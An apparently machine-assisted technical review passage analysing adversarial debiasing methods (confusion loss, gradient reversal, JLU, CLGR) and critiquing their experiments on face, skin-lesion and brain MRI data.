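The confusion gradient moves every face's features along the line w₁ − w₂ towards the head's decision boundary, where p = ½. If a woman's features already lie on the men's side, it moves them back towards the women's side. Gradient reversal instead moves all women's features one way and all men's the other, even after they have crossed the boundary.

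The backbone can lower the confusion loss by moving faces close to the head's decision boundary, without removing any information. Suppose a single feature is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the head gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. If the backbone shrinks the feature to +0.01 and −0.01, the same head gives 0.505, and the confusion loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum. A head with weights 100 times larger would give 0.88 again.

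*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) removes gender and ethnicity from the features of a face-recognition system by maximising the entropy of a classifier's output. The method rescales each feature within the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before it enters the classifier, so shrinking all the features together no longer raises the entropy.

### The optimum with an ideal head

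The argument for the confusion loss is clearest when the head is as good as possible. Roy and Boddeti prove that, for a fixed backbone, the head with the lowest expected cross-entropy outputs the true posterior p(k|z), the proportion of images with features z that have value k. If 70% of the faces with some feature vector belong to women, the ideal gender head outputs 0.7 for "woman".

With this head, the expected confusion loss is the average over z of −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|z). *Jensen's inequality* states that for a convex function, such as −log, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The average of p(k|z) over all images is simply πₖ, the overall frequency of value k. Hence

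E[C] ≥ −(1/K) Σₖ log πₖ

The two sides are equal only if p(k|z) is the same for every z that occurs. The features and the attribute are then independent, which is the same as marginal invariance. If all K attribute values are equally common, the right-hand side is log K.

Gradient reversal has the same ideal optimum as the confusion loss. Pittaluga and colleagues show that, with an ideal head, raising the head's cross-entropy is equivalent to lowering the *mutual information* between the features and the attribute. Mutual information measures how much knowing one of two quantities reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only when they are independent. The choice between the two losses therefore depends on how training reaches the optimum and what happens when it falls short.

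Away from the optimum, the two losses weight the remaining information differently. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men overall, and the ideal head is 99.9% certain that a particular face is a woman's. That face contributes 2.76 to the expected confusion loss above the floor, but only 0.69 to the mutual information, where no face can contribute more than log 2 (also about 0.69). The confusion loss thus puts much more weight on faces that the ideal head can classify with near certainty.

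Gradient reversal has one theoretical advantage. The head minimises the same quantity that the backbone maximises, so at the head's optimum, a small change to its weights has no first-order effect on that quantity. The backbone's gradient with the head held fixed is therefore the true gradient of the mutual information, apart from its sign. This reasoning doesn't apply to the confusion loss, because the head does not minimise it. The confusion loss's gradient with the head held fixed leaves out how the optimal head would change as the features change. Jensen's inequality identifies the best features for the confusion loss, but it doesn't prove that the alternating updates will find them.

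Neither argument covers the whole training problem. A single-layer head usually cannot represent the true posterior, and the task loss changes the backbone at the same time. If the label and the attribute are correlated, the task loss and the confusion loss cannot both reach their minimum.

### Unequal class frequencies

In the earlier example, where 90% of the faces are men, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound of −½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or 1.204. An ideal head with uninformative features has exactly this loss.

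Independent features still give the lowest expected loss, but the loss for a single face can now be misleading. Suppose the features of some faces raise the probability of "woman" from 10% to 40%. The confusion loss for these faces is 0.71, far below the 1.204 at 10%, although their features reveal more about gender. The average loss rises only because of the other faces. If one face in five is at 40%, the rest must average 2.5% to keep the overall frequency at 10%. If each is at exactly 2.5%, its loss is 1.86, and the average over all faces is 1.63.

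This matters because each backbone step uses a fixed head. An ideal linear head on uninformative features would have equal weight vectors for women and men, so no gradient would reach the features. In practice, the two vectors will differ slightly. With unequal frequencies, the gradient for every face is about 0.4 times that difference, in the same direction, so the backbone keeps shifting all the faces towards "woman". With equal frequencies, the multiplier would be close to zero.

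The inverse-frequency weights that Alvi and colleagues used solve this problem. An ideal head trained with the weights outputs

qₖ(z) = [p(k|z)/πₖ] / Σⱼ [p(j|z)/πⱼ]

If the features carry no information about the attribute, p(k|z) = πₖ. Every ratio is then 1, the output is 1/K for each class, and the floor is again log K. For the face whose probability of "woman" rose to 40%, the ratios are 4 for "woman" and 0.67 for "man", so the head outputs 0.86 for "woman". The confusion loss for that face is 1.05, which is above the floor of 0.693, as it should be.

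Öztürk and colleagues balance the batches instead, as Preložnik and Špiclin did for scanners. In the 90/10 example, inverse-frequency weighting would count each woman nine times as much as each man, while balanced batches would include each woman nine times as often.

### Training on inverted labels

Another well-known remedy for the weak early gradient of reversal comes from GANs. The backbone minimises the head's cross-entropy with the labels swapped, so that the target for a woman's face is "man". The gradient at the score of the correct class is then p, the probability the head assigns to that class. When the head is 99% certain of the right answer, this gradient is 0.99, compared with 0.01 under reversal.

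Tzeng and colleagues, who also discuss reversal and the confusion loss in their 2017 paper, consider this loss suitable when one of the two distributions stays fixed, as the real images do in a GAN. Their own adaptation method meets this condition because it keeps the source features fixed and trains a separate backbone for the target images. They expect training to oscillate when both distributions can change, because the classifier can flip the sign of its prediction once the backbone reaches its optimum. In bias removal, both distributions can change because women's and men's faces pass through the same backbone.

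For two classes, the confusion loss is exactly the average of the ordinary cross-entropy and the inverted-label loss:

C = ½ [−log p] + ½ [−log(1 − p)]

The inverted-label half has the larger gradient when the head is confident and right, which lowers the head's confidence, and the ordinary half has the larger gradient when the head is confident and wrong. The two gradients cancel at p = ½. The confusion loss therefore has a strong gradient early in training but doesn't reward making the head wrong.

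Pittaluga and colleagues propose a different correction for binary attributes. They set the target to the opposite of the head's current prediction. Like the confusion loss, this lowers the head's confidence whether its prediction is right or wrong. But the gradient with respect to the predicted class's score equals that class's probability, so it is still just over 0.5 when the two classes are almost equally likely. A step can easily overshoot, and the target then switches to the other class.

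### Learning Not to Learn and CLGR

Some methods use gradient reversal together with a loss that favours an even output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, start from the mutual information between the features and the bias attribute. It equals the entropy of the attribute minus the entropy that remains once the features are known. The first entropy depends only on the data, so the backbone has to raise the second. Calculating it exactly would require the true posterior, and Kim and colleagues substitute the bias head's output. The backbone then minimises

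L_task − λH − μL_bias

where H is the average entropy of the head's outputs, L_bias is the head's cross-entropy, and λ and μ are weights. The head minimises L_bias as usual. The entropy term trains the backbone with the head held fixed, and a gradient reversal layer supplies the last term. Later papers abbreviate the method to LNTL.

The entropy and reversal terms would measure the same thing with an ideal head, because the average cross-entropy of a head that outputs the true posterior equals the average entropy of its outputs, but they behave differently with a real head. For two classes, the gradient of the entropy term at the score of the correct class is λp(1 − p) log[p/(1 − p)]. With λ = 1, this is 0.20 at p = 0.9 and 0.05 at p = 0.99. The entropy gradient therefore shrinks when the head is very confident, much as the reversal gradient does, while the confusion gradient rises towards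 0.5. At an even split, the entropy gradient is zero, but the reversal term still contributes 0.5μ.

The hybrid *CLGR* (confusion loss with gradient reversal) replaces the entropy term with the confusion loss. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei named it, though Kim and colleagues had already tried the combination. The bias-classification loss changes only the bias head in JLU, but in CLGR its gradient also reaches the backbone, with the sign reversed.

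Adding gradient reversal to the confusion loss changes where the backbone's updates stop. If the confusion loss has weight 1 and reversal has weight 0.25, the gradient at the correct class's score for a fixed two-class head is (p − ½) + 0.25(1 − p), where p is the probability the head gives that class. This gradient is zero at p = ⅓, so the backbone would train until the head gave the correct class a probability of one third. With a reversal weight of 0.5 or more, the gradient isn't zero at any p above zero, and the backbone would keep making the head more wrong. The head's own training has to correct this, as it does in plain gradient reversal.

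The reversal gradient that remains near the bias head's decision boundary could still be useful. If the confusion loss has moved the faces close to the boundary but the women are still slightly on one side, the gradient of the confusion loss is almost zero, while reversal continues to move the women and men towards each other.

Kim and colleagues compared the losses by training networks on photographs in which every dog was bright and every cat dark, then testing them on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 75.0% for the baseline, 83.6% with reversal, 85.3% with the confusion loss and 89.4% with both. When they swapped the training and test sets, reversal and the confusion loss each reached 78.1%, and the combination reached 86.1%.

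## The first experiments, on face images

Alvi and colleagues presented JLU in September 2018 at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision. They tested it in three experiments on photographs of faces, comparing it each time with a baseline trained only on the task. They didn't test gradient reversal, so the paper has no evidence on which of the two losses works better.

### The pictures and their labels

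The age and gender labels came from the IMDB collection, which holds 460,723 face images of 20,284 celebrities. In *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool explain that they automatically downloaded the pictures from the IMDb profiles of the site's 100,000 most popular actors and calculated each age from the date of birth and the date of the photograph. They say they cannot vouch for the ages, partly because many pictures are stills from films that may have taken a long time to produce. Some photographs are dated before the actor was born. *FP-Age* (2021) traces other errors to a weak face detector. When a picture showed several faces, the procedure kept the one with the highest detection score, even if it belonged to a co-star.

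Alvi and colleagues cleaned these labels with a commercial service from Microsoft. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested that service's gender classifier in spring 2017 on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. In *Gender Shades*, they reported an error rate of 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 0% for lighter-skinned men. If the classifier performed similarly on film stars, the cleaning removed correctly labelled pictures of darker-skinned women more often than those of lighter-skinned men. The test set came from the same cleaned pictures, so the results for age and gender apply to faces that a commercial classifier could already label fairly well.

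Nobody can now repeat this step as published. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company closed the gender and age estimates to new customers on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. One substitute comes from Kim and colleagues' *Learning Not to Learn*, which filtered the IMDB collection with pretrained age and gender networks and kept 112,340 images. Another comes from *FP-Age*, which used a face-recognition network to group the faces in each actor's pictures, without estimating anyone's age or gender, and kept 287,683.

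Alvi and colleagues named their collection of 14,000 ancestral-origin images Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild. They searched Bing for 43 terms such as "German" or "Polish", combined with "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl", and got 20,000 images before removing duplicates. They sorted the faces into four groups: sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian subcontinent, Europe and East Asia. The collection has about as many males as females, and more than a third of the faces are not frontal. The labels depend on which images the search engine returned for a nationality and how each person looked to the sorters, so they may not match the person's actual ancestry.

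The head-pose data came from AFLW, an existing face collection, and was sorted into five classes by how far the head turns left or right. The dataset included mirror images of the non-frontal faces and had 24,000 pictures for training and 6,000 for testing, with equal numbers in each class.

### Age estimation with gender removed

The first experiment was age estimation with a single bias head for gender. It used the test set with equal numbers of women and men in each age band, so a network that ignored gender should have produced nearly the same distribution of predicted ages for both.

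JLU reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted ages of women and men by almost half, from 0.049 for the baseline to 0.027. For comparison, the divergence is 0.047 between an even split and a 65/35 split, and 0.030 between an even split and a 62/38 split.

Some of the remaining divergence of 0.027 may have been sampling noise, because the women and men in the test set are different people. If a network treated both groups identically and sorted n women and n men into 12 age bands, the divergence between the two sets of predictions would still average about 11/n, which is 0.011 for 1,000 people of each gender and 0.027 for 400. Alvi and colleagues don't give the size of the test set, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.027 was bias.

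Removing gender reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1% overall, from 78.4% to 77.4% for women and from 79.4% to 78.9% for men. A prediction counted as correct if it fell in the true age band or a neighbouring one, so a network could guess one band too young for every woman and one band too old for every man and still score 100%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the bias, and the divergence is more useful.

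The other evidence that JLU removed gender from the features was a pair of t-SNE plots. t-SNE places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours tend to stay together. Women and men occupied separate regions in the baseline's plot. These regions disappeared with JLU, and Alvi and colleagues concluded that the features were no longer separable by gender.

A plot like this can't establish that. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show a dataset that t-SNE draws as a shapeless blob, even though all but one deliberately placed point split easily into two clusters. They also prove that any plot with clear clusters could have come from data whose clusters are barely separated, so the gap in the baseline's plot doesn't measure how strongly its features encoded gender.

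An attribute is especially easy to miss in a t-SNE plot when the features have many dimensions. Suppose each of the 4,096 features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, except that one of them also shifts by +2 for women and −2 for men. A classifier that uses only that feature is right 98% of the time. The squared distance between two faces is about 8,200 and varies by about 180 from pair to pair, while a difference in gender adds only 16. Each face would therefore have neighbours of both genders, and t-SNE, which works from distances, could easily mix the two groups.

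### Gender classification from extremely skewed data

The second experiment reversed the roles of age and gender. Alvi and colleagues used two artificial subsets of the IMDB pictures, one with only young women and old men and the other with only old women and young men. On each subset they trained two gender classifiers, a baseline and a JLU network with a bias head for age, then tested both on the balanced test set.

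| Training data | Baseline | JLU |
|---|---|---|
| Young women and old men | 70% | 86% |
| Old women and young men | 62% | 82% |

A network that guessed gender from age alone would have scored 50% on the test set, so even the baselines had learned something about gender. But their mistakes reflected the link between age and gender in their training data. The baseline trained on young women and old men often classified older people as male and younger people as female. With JLU, the age distributions of the people classified as female and male were closer to the true ones.

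This is the largest benefit in the paper, but the JLU networks still scored well below the 99% that a classifier trained without the artificial skew reached on the cleaned IMDB pictures. Relative to that figure, JLU recovered 16 of the 29 percentage points lost in the first case and 20 of the 37 lost in the second. The comparison is rough because the skewed subsets were also smaller than the full training set.

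The improvement is puzzling in theory. Age determines gender in these subsets, so features without any trace of age should be useless for predicting gender too. Knowing whether the age head was trained on the skewed pictures or on a wider sample would help, but the paper doesn't specify.

The paper also defines the subsets in two ways. In the text, the young people are aged 0 to 30 and the old people 40 or over, but a figure caption gives the ages as under 35 and above 45. Both definitions leave a ten-year gap, but a 42-year-old would count as old under the text's definition and be left out under the caption's. Kim and colleagues followed the text when they rebuilt the subsets, using 0 to 29 and 40 or over.

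### Three attributes removed at once

In the third experiment, Alvi and colleagues made age, ancestral origin, gender and head pose the task in turn, with the other three as bias attributes. Each cell in the table gives the baseline accuracy, then the accuracy with JLU. Bold numbers are for the task, and the rest show how well a classifier could predict a bias attribute from the features.

| Task | Age (chance 0.08) | Ancestral origin (chance 0.25) | Gender (chance 0.50) | Pose (chance 0.20) |
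|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | **0.79 → 0.74** | 0.83 → 0.25 | 0.99 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.24 |
| Ancestral origin | 0.58 → 0.12 | **0.94 → 0.95** | 0.99 → 0.51 | 0.56 → 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.70 → 0.12 | 0.85 → 0.26 | **0.99 → 0.99** | 0.62 → 0.22 |
| Pose | 0.68 → 0.12 | 0.88 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.57 | **0.84 → 0.84** |

Alvi and colleagues summarise each removal as "% unlearned", the fall in accuracy as a share of the largest possible fall. For gender in the age network, this is

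(0.99 − 0.56) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.43 / 0.49 = 88%

The 88% describes how far one classifier's accuracy moved towards guessing, which is different from the share of gender information that the network lost.

In 9 of the 12 cases, accuracy fell to within five points of chance. Gender stayed outside that margin in the age and pose networks, at 0.56 and 0.57. The clearest failure was ancestral origin in the pose network, where accuracy remained at 0.39 against a chance level of 0.25 (78% unlearned). A five-point margin is also looser for some attributes than for others. Age fell within it in all three networks with an accuracy of 0.12, one and a half times the chance level.

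The table's 0.79 for age as a task is probably not comparable with its 0.58 to 0.70 for age as a bias attribute. The age task also counted a neighbouring band as correct, so random guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. A chance level of 0.08 makes sense if only the exact band, out of about 12, counts as correct.

Before JLU, gender could be predicted with 99% accuracy from the features of every network, including the pose network, even though estimating pose doesn't obviously require it. The gender information probably came from pretraining on face recognition. If so, JLU mostly erased information that the backbone already had, and the high baseline figures don't measure how much bias the networks learned from the task data.

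Only the age network clearly got worse at its own task, with its score falling from 0.79 to 0.74. Alvi and colleagues note that its training data had a strong gender bias. That bias can't fully explain the drop, because removing gender alone from an age network in the first experiment lowered performance by only 0.8 points. The other bias heads, for pose and ancestral origin, may account for some of the additional drop, even though each had only a third of the usual weight.

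The accuracies after JLU come from the bias heads used in training, which may not have fully adapted to the backbone's latest changes. A stricter test is to train new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the final features. When Öztürk and colleagues applied the linear method from *Null It Out* to face-recognition features, a linear probe for gender was near chance, but a nonlinear one still scored about 95%.

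### Single runs and frozen layers

Alvi and colleagues give one number for each result, with no repeated runs or error bars. This matters because networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on test data unlike their training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found substantial differences of this kind in image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures. In *CAMEO* (2026), a debiasing method for skin images raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 points over five seeds, but the gain from a single seed ranged from 1.8 to 13.2 points.

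The gains of 16 and 20 points on the skewed subsets exceed that range and are consistent with each other, so the seed alone is unlikely to explain them, though it may have affected their exact size. The 0.8-point loss in the first experiment is so small that a second run might have shown a gain instead.

The frozen convolutional layers make it harder to generalise from any of the three experiments. JLU only had to retrain two layers, and their input came from layers pretrained on faces. This may have helped a lot on the skewed subsets. The pretrained layers had learned from a much broader set of faces, so they presumably encoded gender in ways that didn't depend on age, and the JLU network could use those features once the age head penalised the shortcut.

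Kim and colleagues got much smaller gains with the same loss. It raised gender accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6% after training on young women and old men, and from 69.75% to 69.9% after training on old women and young men. The smaller gains could be due to their unbalanced test set, their ResNet-18 network, or its pretraining on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, rather than on a face-recognition task.

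## Tests on skin-lesion and brain images

Medical images contain traces of how they were taken. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion or lay a ruler next to it, clinics use different cameras, and brain scanners differ in make, magnetic field strength and settings. These traces can correlate with the diagnosis even though they aren't part of the disease. For example, if doctors mostly mark the lesions that worry them, images with ink will show cancer more often than images without it.

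Networks detect these traces easily. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven artefacts by hand in 2,594 skin pictures, including dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers and ink. Networks trained to detect them reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.98, and still scored 0.71 to 0.98 when a black box hid 90% of each picture. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain scans from six research sites to 12 × 12 × 12 points, and a simple classifier still identified the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.33 when identifying the person's sex.

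Bias heads can be used without cleaning up the pictures or asking doctors to stop making pen marks. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei argue that cropping out the marks takes an experienced dermatologist, that cutting away the surrounding skin can discard useful information, and that it is unrealistic to expect every dermatologist to change their habits.

### Pen marks and rulers

In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested a proprietary classifier on 130 lesions, with and without pen marks, and found that it did much worse on the marked versions. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had no access to that classifier or its training data, so they created a similar bias in their own network. They took dermoscopic pictures (close-ups of the skin surface) from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, or ISIC, and deleted every benign lesion with pen marks. The remaining marked lesions were all malignant, and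 they duplicated each one 20 times with random alterations. They did the same for rulers, with 18 duplicates.

The test set was Winkler's 130 lesions (23 malignant and 107 benign), each pictured once plain and once marked with ink. Because the lesions are the same, a lower score on the marked pictures must come from the ink. The pictures from Winkler's later ruler study weren't available, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei pasted rulers onto the plain ones. They trained each network with six random seeds. The table gives the mean AUC and, for the pictures with artefacts, the standard deviation over seeds.

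| Training | Pen-mark network, plain | Pen-mark network, marked | Ruler network, plain | Ruler network, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.990 | 0.902 ± 0.013 | 0.999 | 0.831 ± 0.022 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 ± 0.019 | 0.992 | 0.938 ± 0.017 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 ± 0.023 | 0.997 | 0.874 ± 0.031 |
| CLGR (hybrid) | 0.998 | 0.949 ± 0.022 | 0.999 | 0.958 ± 0.018 |

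With rulers, the confusion loss recovered almost two thirds of the AUC the baseline lost, and the hybrid recovered three quarters. With pen marks, the confusion loss raised AUC by only 0.015, about 1.6 standard errors with six seeds, while its gain with rulers was more than 9 standard errors. Learning Not to Learn scored best of the three methods on pen marks and worst on rulers. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei don't explain this pattern and suggest it as a topic for further research.

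The pen-mark result looks worse when measured by accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5. On the marked pictures, accuracy was 83.6% with the confusion loss, slightly below the baseline's 85.3%. Calling every lesion benign would be right 82.3% of the time. On the ruler pictures, accuracy was 68.2% for the baseline, 83.5% with the confusion loss and 89.9% with the hybrid.

Debiasing barely reduced performance on plain pictures, but these lesions were so easy to classify that every network was nearly perfect. The bias was also artificial and much stronger than one would expect in a clinic, where some benign lesions have pen marks too.

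### Removing traces of the camera

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to remove traces of the camera, using the original ISIC pictures without the artificial skew. They used picture dimensions as the labels and kept the eight most common sizes, which covered 98% of the pictures. They then tested the networks on three other collections. Atlas has a dermoscopic picture and an ordinary ("clinical") photograph of each of 1,011 lesions, Asan has 852 clinical photographs from a hospital in Seoul, and MClass has 100 pictures of each kind. The dermoscopic MClass pictures also come from the ISIC archive, so the researchers removed any overlap from the training data. The clinical photographs are the harder test because the training pictures were all dermoscopic.

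The table gives the AUC of the baseline and then of the confusion loss, for two of the five architectures they tried.

| Test set | ResNeXt-101 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, dermoscopic | 0.819 → 0.817 | 0.802 → 0.746 |
| Atlas, clinical | 0.616 → 0.674 | 0.606 → 0.541 |
| Asan, clinical | 0.768 → 0.857 | 0.704 → 0.617 |
| MClass, dermoscopic | 0.853 → 0.908 | 0.877 → 0.809 |
| MClass, clinical | 0.744 → 0.768 | 0.819 → 0.808 |

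The confusion loss raised four of the five scores with ResNeXt-101 but lowered all five with ResNet-101, although the two architectures are closely related. Over all five architectures, it raised 18 of 25 scores, with an average change of +0.042 across all 25. The hybrid raised 16 scores and Learning Not to Learn raised 10.

The paper concentrates on ResNeXt-101, which Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose because it had the highest score on three of the five test sets. Two of those three scores came from networks trained with the confusion loss, so this choice favoured the method. In the main text's summary of the ResNeXt-101 results, the baseline row mistakenly repeats the figures for another architecture, EfficientNet-B3. This makes the confusion loss seem to raise the Asan score from 0.477 to 0.857, but the correct baseline, given in the appendix, is 0.768.

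The smaller differences, such as the gain of 0.024 on the clinical MClass photographs, may well be noise, though the gain of 0.089 on Asan is hard to dismiss as noise. The paper gives no spread over seeds for this experiment, but it reports two sets of scores for Learning Not to Learn on ResNeXt-101 with camera labels, and they differ by up to 0.028. Each MClass set has only 20 malignant lesions, so an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.06, although two networks tested on the same lesions share some of that error.

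### Several bias heads at once

In the face experiments, JLU removed three attributes at once with only a small loss in task accuracy. Bissoto and colleagues tried to remove seven artefacts, using one bias head for each. They used Learning Not to Learn rather than JLU, so their results are evidence about combining heads but not about the confusion loss.

Bissoto and colleagues tested the networks on a "trap set", in which the correlation between artefacts and malignancy was reversed between the training and test pictures. A plain ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.447, worse than guessing, and the seven heads raised it only to 0.514. Replacing everything outside the lesion with the average training picture worked better, at 0.624. The heads were more useful on the Atlas pictures, where the AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.760 for dermoscopic pictures and from 0.658 to 0.682 for clinical ones. More training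 data, deeper heads and a later attachment point didn't improve the results. They concluded that debiasing methods were "not ready" to solve the problem for skin lesions.

The position of the heads may have contributed. In the ResNet-18, they came after the second of four blocks, so the last two blocks could have learned to use any artefact information that remained.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei replied that testing seven heads together can't show which ones work, because some may have interfered with each other or lowered the whole network's performance. They therefore tested each head alone before combining any, again on ResNeXt-101 with the original ISIC images.

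A single camera head trained with the confusion loss had an average AUC of 0.805 over the five test sets, compared with 0.760 for the baseline. All 14 pairs tested, each with a camera head and either a pen-mark or a ruler head, had lower averages than the single head, between 0.625 and 0.786. Adding a ruler head, also trained with the confusion loss, lowered the average to 0.764, almost the same as the baseline. On the clinical MClass photographs, however, 11 of the 14 pairs did better than the single head.

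This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads, because the paired heads also had a lower learning rate and may have adapted more slowly to changes in the features.

Dinsdale and colleagues trained a brain-age network with two bias heads, one for the scanner and one for sex. When they added the sex head, the accuracy of predicting sex from the features fell from 96% to 54%. Scanner accuracy stayed near chance, and the age errors did not change significantly. Removal also worked when 80% of the people from one scanner were men and 80% from the other were women. In both cases, sex was roughly unrelated to age, which was the label, and Dinsdale and colleagues say the good results depend on this.

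### Skin tone, age and sex

Most pictures in the common skin-lesion collections show light skin. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, tested whether a bias head for skin tone would help with darker skin. They trained networks on tumour pictures of skin types 1 and 2 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and tested them on the other types. The hybrid raised the AUC from 0.872 to 0.883 for types 3 and 4, and from 0.835 to 0.853 for types 5 and 6. The gap between these groups shrank by about a fifth, from 0.037 to 0.030. Learning Not to Learn left both scores almost unchanged. One limitation is that the bias head had no examples of dark skin to learn from.

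The ISIC pictures have no skin-tone labels, so a program estimated each picture's skin type from the lightest of eight small patches taken from its edges. On pictures with human labels, the estimate was within one type of the label 60.6% of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 44% if all six types were equally common. The program also assigned far too many ISIC pictures to type 6, perhaps because of dark lighting.

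Even with these labels, the confusion loss improved the AUC on all five test sets from the camera experiment. The AUC rose from 0.616 to 0.707 on the clinical Atlas photographs and from 0.744 to 0.859 on the clinical MClass photographs. But the test sets don't have skin-tone labels either, so these gains don't show that the network became fairer.

The skin-tone labels worked surprisingly well given their poor quality, with an average of 0.813 over the five sets, slightly higher than the 0.805 with camera labels. Single heads for pen marks and rulers also beat the baseline, with averages of 0.791 and 0.774. Each of these attributes may have been harming the baseline, or an extra loss of this kind may make a network generalise better whatever its labels are, as other forms of regularisation do. Training a bias head on randomly shuffled labels would help to distinguish these explanations. Bevan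 and Atapour-Abarghouei call for more analysis to confirm that the improvement came from removing the targeted bias.

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on ISIC training sets with controlled proportions of men and women. One had no extra head, one had an adversarial head, and one had a "reinforcing" head, which trains the backbone to predict the patient's sex instead of hiding it. Both types of head narrowed or closed the performance gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly female, but helped only marginally when the data were mostly male. Their adversarial loss was not the confusion loss, but if learning an attribute and unlearning it have similar benefits, removing the attribute can't fully explain the improvement. In the experiments on age, all three kinds of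 network did best on younger patients, whatever the age distribution of the training data.

Correa-Medero, Patel and Banerjee (2023) obtained a more favourable result in *Adversarial Debiasing techniques towards 'fair' skin lesion classification*. They identified the layer where skin colour was easiest to detect and applied adversarial training to that layer. They report that the network then identified malignant lesions equally well on light and dark skin.

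### Scanner differences in brain scans

Brain studies are often small, so researchers pool magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from several studies. The pooled scans then differ by scanner as well as by person. Dinsdale and colleagues used the confusion loss to remove scanner information from a network that estimates a person's age. They trained it on scans from three studies that used different scanners: 5,508 from UK Biobank, 813 from OASIS and 452 from Whitehall II.

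After ordinary training, a classifier could identify the scanner from the frozen features with 96% accuracy. After unlearning, the bias head continued training on the frozen features until it stopped improving, and its accuracy was then 34%, where chance is 33%.

The average age error fell from 4.19 to 3.90 years on OASIS and from 2.89 to 2.56 on Whitehall, and rose from 3.24 to 3.38 on Biobank. Besides adding unlearning, Dinsdale and colleagues had changed the task loss so that each dataset counted equally, which stopped Biobank from dominating. Most of the improvement came from this change, which alone gave errors of 3.90 on OASIS, 2.62 on Whitehall and 3.55 on Biobank. Adding unlearning made no difference on OASIS and reduced the errors on Whitehall and Biobank by 0.06 and 0.17 years.

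Unlearning might be more useful for scanners absent from the training data. The next table gives the age error in years for networks trained on two datasets and tested on the third.

| Unseen dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weight per dataset | Equal weight and unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

Only the Biobank result shows a large benefit, but its error and standard deviation (3.38 ± 2.64) are identical to those of the network trained on all three datasets. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.

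The method also worked with many small datasets. On ABIDE, an autism study with 16 sites and as few as 27 training scans per site, the accuracy of identifying the site fell from 55.9% to 6.4%, close to the 6.25% expected by chance. Errors in predicting age fell at every site except one, where the people were much older than elsewhere.

Dinsdale and colleagues also tried gradient reversal, but it was unstable. With two datasets, the bias head ended up identifying the scanner with 7.2% accuracy. As with the confidently wrong gender head, this means the features still separated the scanners.

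A network trained this way works for only one task, so each new question requires new training. Cackowski and colleagues avoided this by applying the confusion loss inside a network that outputs corrected scans, which researchers can use for any task. They left out connections that bypass the debiased features, because those connections could have carried scanner information to the output.

### Outlining tissue and lesions

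Skip connections are essential to the U-Net, the standard network for outlining structures in medical images. Its encoder compresses the scan in several stages, its decoder expands the result back to full size, and the skip connections pass the features of each encoder stage directly to the decoder. When Dinsdale and colleagues attached the bias head only at the most compressed stage, a classifier could still identify the scanner from the final features with 100% accuracy. Attaching the head near the output reduced this accuracy to 51%, where chance is 50%. The quality of the outlines barely changed. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline from 0 to 1, went from 0.906 to 0.910 on Biobank and from 0.915 to 0.916 on OASIS. The benefit was larger when few or none of the OASIS scans had outlines to learn from.

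Preložnik and Špiclin took up the method in 2026 for a harder task, outlining small lesions in the brain's white matter. They added bias heads to nnU-Net, a widely used version of the U-Net, and trained it on scans from two scanners. They selected the best variant on 50 scans from three other scanners and left those out of the final test, which used 103 scans from three more datasets. The Dice scores were:

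| Unseen dataset | nnU-Net | With Dinsdale's method | With heads at the three deepest stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSEG | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.635 |
| MSLJ | 0.523 | 0.501 | 0.574 |
| ISBI | 0.609 | 0.588 | 0.674 |

Dinsdale's method did worse than nnU-Net without unlearning. Preložnik and Špiclin used their own implementation of it, which they report was unstable and needed a lot of tuning, so the original might have done better. Their own version of unlearning found more of the lesions but also produced more false ones. On MSSEG, the proportion of predicted lesions that were false rose from 28% to 38%. A separate system trained on 491 cases and two types of scan did much better on MSLJ, scoring 0.742, so more varied training data may help more than unlearning.

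The improvement may not have come from removing scanner information. After unlearning at the three deepest stages, bias heads there identified the scanner with 48% to 67% accuracy, where chance is 50%. At the three shallowest stages, accuracy was still 100%, and the skip connections pass features from those stages directly to the decoder. When Preložnik and Špiclin applied unlearning to all six stages, accuracy stayed between 65% and 99% at every stage except the deepest, and the outlines were worse.

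### Dataset differences in frozen foundation models

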